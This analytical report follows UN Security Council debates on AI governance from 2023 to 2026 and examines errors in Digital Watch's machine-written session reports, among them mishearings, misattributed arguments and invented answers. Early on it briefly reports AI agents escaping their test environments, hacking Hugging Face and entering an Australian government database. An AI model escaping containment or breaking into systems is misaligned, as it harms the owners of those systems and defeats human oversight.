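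According to the Stimson Center, Russia again said that work on AI in the Council would duplicate the work of other UN forums. CADE's article doesn't mention Russia.

#### 23 September 2026

France called this meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

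By then the risk was less hypothetical. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. These incidents made LeCun's 2024 reassurance, which was about the AI of that time, less convincing.

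The briefers included Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He wanted international standards for measuring what AI can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to have ways of checking the abilities of advanced systems, which was close to what Clark, also of Anthropic, had requested three years before. Bengio went further and called for licensing of the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control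 risk*.

The governments disagreed more than the briefers did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported. Fu Cong, speaking for China, opposed "digital hegemony" by major powers and called AI a shared asset for all humanity, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Liberia argued that any technology that affects warfare and sovereignty is "squarely within the purview of the Council". 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, that Russia agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls.

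#### 24 November 2026

Two months later the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres asked for common minimum requirements for the most advanced AI, shared methods of checking its risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted governments to hold AI companies to account as they do the makers of aircraft and medicines. He warned in particular of AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and between states.

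### Which governments moved?

The table shows how the five permanent members, each of which has a veto, answered the question of who should govern AI.

| | July 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Presented its own national frameworks for AI risk and rights | The Council should help to set norms and eventually enforce them | No centralised control by international bodies | Dialogue must not turn into global governance |
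| China | International cooperation, with the UN involved | No rules imposed by a small group of countries | A consensus on global governance | No "digital hegemony"; AI as a shared asset |
| Russia | Too early for the Council | Not a separate subject for the Council | Council work would duplicate other forums | National controls; talks between governments, by consensus |
| United Kingdom | Build on existing bodies and hold a safety summit | Summits, UN agreements and capacity building | Resilience in the face of very powerful AI | Governments must ensure safety and make companies transparent |
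| France | International cooperation, with the UN involved | Inclusive governance, and a summit in Paris | The Council may discuss AI, in step with other forums | Common rules made within the UN |

The United States changed its position the most, within nine months, and the main reason was surely the change of president in January 2025. Washington now rejects a UN body with authority over AI, but it doesn't rule out every agreement, since the Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the US and China on AI incidents. Russia's position has hardly changed. Washington and Moscow, whose delegations clashed bitterly in December 2024, now both resist a stronger role for the UN in governing AI, though for different reasons.

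The speakers have mostly agreed in principle that humans should stay in control of weapons, but their governments have made little progress towards a treaty. In 2023 Guterres wanted states to finish negotiating a ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November 2026 he was still asking them to begin. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that around 100 countries had tried to open negotiations in Geneva the week before and failed. Russia told the Council in 2024 that it was premature even to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI.

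Developing countries have been most consistent on unequal access, and their language has become angrier. Mozambique said in 2023 that resources were "not evenly distributed". In 2025 Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. The minister pointed out that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. No government argued against wider access, but governments disagree about who pays for it, and the Council doesn't fund development.

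### What did the debates lead to?

In October 2024, under Switzerland's presidency, the Security Council's members jointly said they were determined to take scientific advances into account more systematically. They have found it harder to agree on AI itself. When Slovenia initiated a statement on AI and security at the end of 2025, only France, Denmark and Greece joined it, according to the Stimson Center, and the statement took no position on how to govern AI.

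The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a study from September 2026, describes a Council that understands the issue but has no machinery for acting on it. It identifies five gaps:

- The Council has no regular source of technical expertise on AI.
- It doesn't consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
- Its existing methods make it hard to establish who is responsible for an attack that involves AI.
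- It hasn't worked out when AI might contribute to a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the UN Charter. Such a finding opens the way to sanctions or military force.
- It makes less use of AI in its own work than other parts of the UN do.

The study's proposals are cautious. A new Council body or agenda item for AI would need more agreement among the permanent members than exists, so the study recommends adapting what the Council already has, for example through regular briefings and by having its expert groups watch for violations involving technology. This seems realistic, given the American and Russian positions, but it would not give the Council power over the companies whose heads briefed it.

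Within weeks, on 18 November 2026, an informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time. Yi had suggested something similar in 2023. The group may help with the shortage of technical expertise, but only the Council can decide when AI becomes a threat to the peace, and any permanent member can veto that decision.

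## How accurate are the machine-written reports?

The session reports on the Security Council usually get the outline of a meeting right, but they contain many errors. Misheard words are the most common and the easiest to spot. The more serious mistakes occur later in the process, when the software attributes arguments to speakers or answers questions about the meeting.

The UN's verbatim records (S/PV.9381 for July 2023 and S/PV.9821 for December 2024) settle any dispute about wording. But a reader can spot many of the errors without them, because the sentence makes no sense or contradicts another part of the same page.

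### Misheard words

Digital Watch's transcript of the July 2023 debate twice garbles what Guterres said about lethal autonomous weapons, the subject of his most specific demand that day. It has him referring to international principles on "Lethal Autonomous Women's Systems" and, a few minutes later, asking for a treaty against "little or most weapons systems". The table gives more examples, including some from Digital Watch's transcript of the December 2024 meeting.

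| Speaker | Machine transcript | What the speaker meant |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres, 2023 | AI that can "banish anger" | banish hunger |
| Japan, 2023 | an event held with "UNIQLO" | UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute |
| Japan, 2023 | the "Secret military art" | the Secretariat |
| Mozambique, 2023 | "the sources of apprentices" | the sorcerer's apprentice |
| Mozambique, 2023 | "harm the potential" | harness the potential |
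| Guterres, 2024 | "Humanity's end must guide it forward" | humanity's hand |
| France, 2024 | "accompany that resolution" | that revolution |

Mistakes that leave a plausible sentence are more dangerous than obvious ones, such as the claim that Japan discussed terrorism with a clothing chain. At the UN, a "resolution" is a formal decision, so a reader could easily take the French remark as a reference to one. Mozambique also appears to warn of the threat posed by "U.S. artificial intelligence". The "U.S." is almost certainly a mishearing, because the rest of the speech is about AI in general, but it could mislead a reader looking for countries that criticise American technology.

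The transcripts also get names wrong. In the 2024 transcript, LeCun is "Li Kun" in the British speech, "Yan LeQuan" in the Chinese one and "Ian Lacoon" in Sierra Leone's. His name is correct above his own speech, probably because staff enter the speakers' names by hand.

Digital Watch's text can differ in wording from the official record even if the software transcribes every word correctly. Several members speak in languages other than English, and Digital Watch's English text of their speeches follows the live interpreters, while the official English record contains a translation made afterwards.

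#### Sentences that nobody spoke

The strangest passage in the 2023 transcript comes just after Guterres welcomes calls for a new UN body on AI. The transcript wrongly has him saying that he wants the body to get "the United States and the rest of the world" ready for climate change, then repeats most of that sentence. It then returns to what he actually said, which was that the body would help countries get the most out of AI and reduce its risks.

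Speech-recognition software predicts likely words from sound and sometimes produces fluent sentences that match nothing in the recording, as probably happened here. Guterres had just named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a possible model, which may be why the software introduced climate change. Anyone who quoted the passage would wrongly report that the Secretary-General had proposed an AI agency to prepare the United States for climate change.

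A similar fault appears in Switzerland's speech in December 2024, where the transcript lists "the coronavirus" among the digital risks facing refugees, then immediately corrects this to misinformation and online hate speech. Just before that, the transcript describes Switzerland as working with the UN refugee agency on "the development and use of artificial intelligence". This may well be another invention, since an adjacent sentence also begins with the partnership but makes a different point. Few readers would question it because it sounds reasonable.

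The software also loses text. The text of China's speech in December 2024 breaks off in the middle of a sentence about the stability of the global economy. The rest of the speech and Blinken's words giving the floor to Algeria are missing, and the page doesn't mark the gap.

Few of these errors reach the summaries. The 2023 summary refers correctly to lethal autonomous weapons systems and doesn't repeat the sentence about the United States and climate change. The language model that condenses the transcript seems good at guessing what a garbled phrase meant, but it is worse at keeping track of who was speaking.

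### Who argued what

The 2024 page lists one person under a heading for additional speakers, Jacob T. Schwartz, a professor at New York University who was "mentioned but did not speak". Schwartz was a mathematician and computer scientist who died in 2009. LeCun holds a professorship named after him, and Blinken was reading out LeCun's full title. The transcript has a comma between "Schwartz" and "Professor", which led the software to list Schwartz as a separate person. Fei-Fei Li's title, which came next, also included the name of a donor, Sequoia, but the software did not list Sequoia as a speaker.

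This mistake is funny and mostly harmless. The errors in the list of arguments by speaker are neither. At least three of the 24 arguments belong to someone else:

- Russia's only argument is that the "dual-use nature" of AI, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, requires governments to act in advance. Mozambique made that point.
- Britain's only argument is about autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. The supporting quotation, on hackers making attacks harder to trace, comes from Blinken's speech.
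- South Korea's only argument is that transparency and accountability build trust, which is nearly word for word what Malta told the Council.

The list has no entry for the United States, which called and chaired the meeting, or for Mozambique. It attributes at least one point from each of their speeches to another government. Russia spoke for more than nine minutes and objected to the Council taking up AI as a separate subject, but this objection is not among the 24 arguments, so a diplomat who used the list to prepare for a meeting with the Russian delegation would miss it.

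These errors also appear in the software's lists of agreements, which it builds from the same arguments. It lists Russia among the speakers who agreed that AI has both opportunities and risks, but the evidence it gives is the point that Mozambique made.

Some of the other labels don't suit the Security Council. Under "Resolutions and Action Items", the page lists a new UN entity for AI and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Council adopted no such resolution. Guterres had called for the restrictions, but as for the entity, he only recalled welcoming the idea in 2023. Since the Council's resolutions can be binding, this heading is probably the most misleading part of the page.

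The software also describes how remarks influenced the discussion. It reports that LeCun's prediction about open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt) "sparked discussion" about access and governance, but no later speaker in the transcript took up open-source AI. Council members mostly read prepared statements, so one speaker's remark rarely changes what the next one says.

### The statistics

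Digital Watch's event page for the December 2024 meeting gives the total time as "7913.9 min", which would be five and a half days. The figure is actually in seconds. The line below it correctly converts it to two hours, eleven minutes and fifty-four seconds, which makes the error easy to catch.

The count of 19 speakers is also wrong. Fifteen Council members spoke, along with Guterres, LeCun and Li, which makes 18 people. The software gave Blinken two labels, chair and US Secretary of State, and apparently counted him twice.

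The session report lists South Korea's speech as 299 words long, but the transcript on the same page runs to around 700. The statistics depend on the same division of the recording into speeches as the summaries do, so a mistake there affects both, even though the numbers look more objective.

### Answers from meetings that never took place

The event page also has more than 50 ready-made questions with machine-written answers, which are by far the least reliable material in Digital Watch's coverage of the Council.

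The page covers a single meeting, and its statistics list only one session report. But an answer about human dignity quotes speakers at three other sessions, "Ethical Foundations of AI", "AI and Human Rights" and "AI and Social Equity". Another quotes from each of three sessions, on privacy, freedom of expression and discrimination, and an answer on indigenous knowledge refers to Sessions 1, 2 and 3. Some of these sessions might exist elsewhere in Diplo's archive, but the answers present several of them as part of this event and do not name the people quoted.

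Many of the questions have little to do with the meeting. They cover blockchain, synthetic data and intellectual property, which suggests that Diplo wrote them for larger conferences and reused them. When the transcript contained no answer, the software often wrote that there was none, then added several paragraphs and credited them to "other sessions".

Answers that stick to the Council meeting can also be wrong. The software's answer to a question about UN-led talks on AI governance reports a proposal to create an AI ethics committee within the UN, but nobody in the transcript proposes one. The same answer presents a high-level advisory body as a new idea, although Guterres had told the Council that his advisory body had already produced its plan.

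The software also misattributes other speakers' words to Guterres. It quotes him as saying that AI could speed up progress on nearly 80 per cent of the UN's development goals, which was Blinken's claim, and credits him with Guyana's remarks on a network of training centres. This may be because Guterres spoke first and is the best-known name in the transcript. The mistake is particularly bad for a diplomat, since a statement from the Secretary-General carries a different weight from the same statement by the American government.

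Some of the worst answers wrongly claim that a subject was not discussed. Britain mentioned the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights by name, but according to one answer nobody did, perhaps because speakers were concentrating on more urgent matters. Algeria and Sierra Leone both spoke about African regional initiatives, Sierra Leone at length, but according to another answer there was no discussion of regional initiatives, and it goes on to describe policies in Europe, Asia and North America. These errors are harder to catch than false quotations, because readers can search the transcript for a quotation but have little reason to look for a subject they have been told never came up.

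The software was asked what proposals there were for using AI to make the Council more effective, and it replied that it couldn't assist with that request. The transcript contains at least two good answers. France suggested using AI to monitor sanctions, and Switzerland described the tool it had built with Diplo.

Some of the software's answers are sound, such as its reports of Guterres's call for limits on autonomous weapons by 2026 and Li's proposal for an international research institute. But the good and bad answers are written in the same confident style, so a reader can't tell them apart without checking the transcript. Much of this feature fails Diplo's own principle that every AI-generated report should be traceable to its sources.

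### Five claims from the summary

The summary at the top of the 2024 session report is much better. The table compares five of its claims about states with the machine transcript on the same page. This comparison shows whether the software changed anything when it condensed the speeches, but not whether the transcript itself contained errors.

| Claim in the summary | What the transcript shows | Result |
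|---|---|---|
| Russia opposed discussing AI as an individual subject in the Council | Russia did not see the Council as "the appropriate format" for this | Holds |
| China opposed rules made by a small number of countries | China used almost the same words | Holds |
| Slovenia raised the use of AI in current conflicts, citing Gaza | Slovenia referred to reports of AI identifying targets there | Holds |
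| Several speakers mentioned a global AI fund | Guyana and Sierra Leone did; Guterres spoke more generally of "innovative financing" | Partly holds |
| Algeria, Sierra Leone and Guyana highlighted the African Union's approach | Sierra Leone did so in detail and Algeria briefly; Guyana, which is in South America, did not | Partly holds |

Three of the five claims are right and two are partly right. Five claims picked by hand from one page are far too few to give an error rate, and the test doesn't measure what the summary left out.

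Both of the weaker claims are about groups, and the same fault occurs elsewhere in the summary. According to the summary, the United States, China and France "outlined their national AI strategies", but France spoke about international governance and its coming summit in Paris. Claims about a single country seem more reliable, perhaps because the software can take them from one speech without merging several.

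Reports can slightly change the meaning of a statement even when they attribute it to the right speaker. According to the 2023 summary, Guterres "proposed creating a new UN entity". In the transcript, he welcomes calls from some member states to create one. Diplomats choose such verbs carefully, and a Secretary-General takes less of a risk by endorsing an idea from governments than by proposing his own.

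### What Diplo does about errors

Diplo has never presented this material as an official record. The 2023 page opens with a disclaimer that the technology is experimental, that everything on the page is machine-generated, that errors may occur, and that readers should check the content against the UN's record or the video. The disclaimer is clear and prominent, and Diplo deserves credit for it. The note above the chatbot on the 2024 event page is weaker, because it explains what the assistant can answer but doesn't mention that the answers may be wrong.

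Digital Watch prints the transcript under the summary, which is a better safeguard than any disclaimer. Readers can find nearly all the errors described here by searching that one page.

Speed is the other argument in Diplo's favour. Digital Watch noted that Diplo's AI reports on the UN's cybersecurity talks in July 2024 were online before the talks had ended. For a small mission that needs to know the same evening what a neighbouring country said, a flawed report may be far more useful than a perfect record a month later. The argument is weaker for pages that stay online for years, because there is much less reason to leave a false quotation uncorrected once the official record is out.

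### Other ways to check a meeting

The UN's press office publishes accounts of Council meetings, usually within a day. People write these accounts, which name the speakers and quote the main passages. They are not official records either, and they leave a good deal out, but readers can use them to check quickly whether a country took the position that a machine-written summary attributes to it.

The United Nations also runs a site for machine transcripts, with a notice that they come from automatic speech recognition and are not official records. They contain the same kind of mistake that Diplo's software makes. In the transcript of the September 2025 debate, Yoshua Bengio is introduced as "Joshua Vencio" and thanked as "Professor Benjio". Guterres's call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons is correct this time. A bare transcript also avoids the worst problems of Digital Watch's pages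 because it has no lists of arguments or agreements to get wrong.

The verbatim record is still the best source for an exact quotation, and the video is the best until the record appears. The video also shows whether an odd phrase came from the speaker, the interpreter or the software.

AI has improved a great deal since Digital Watch produced these pages, and a current model would probably make far fewer transcription and attribution mistakes. It would not help much with a wrong unit on a web page, or with the use of questions written for a conference to analyse a single Council meeting. Diplo's staff would have to fix those design faults.
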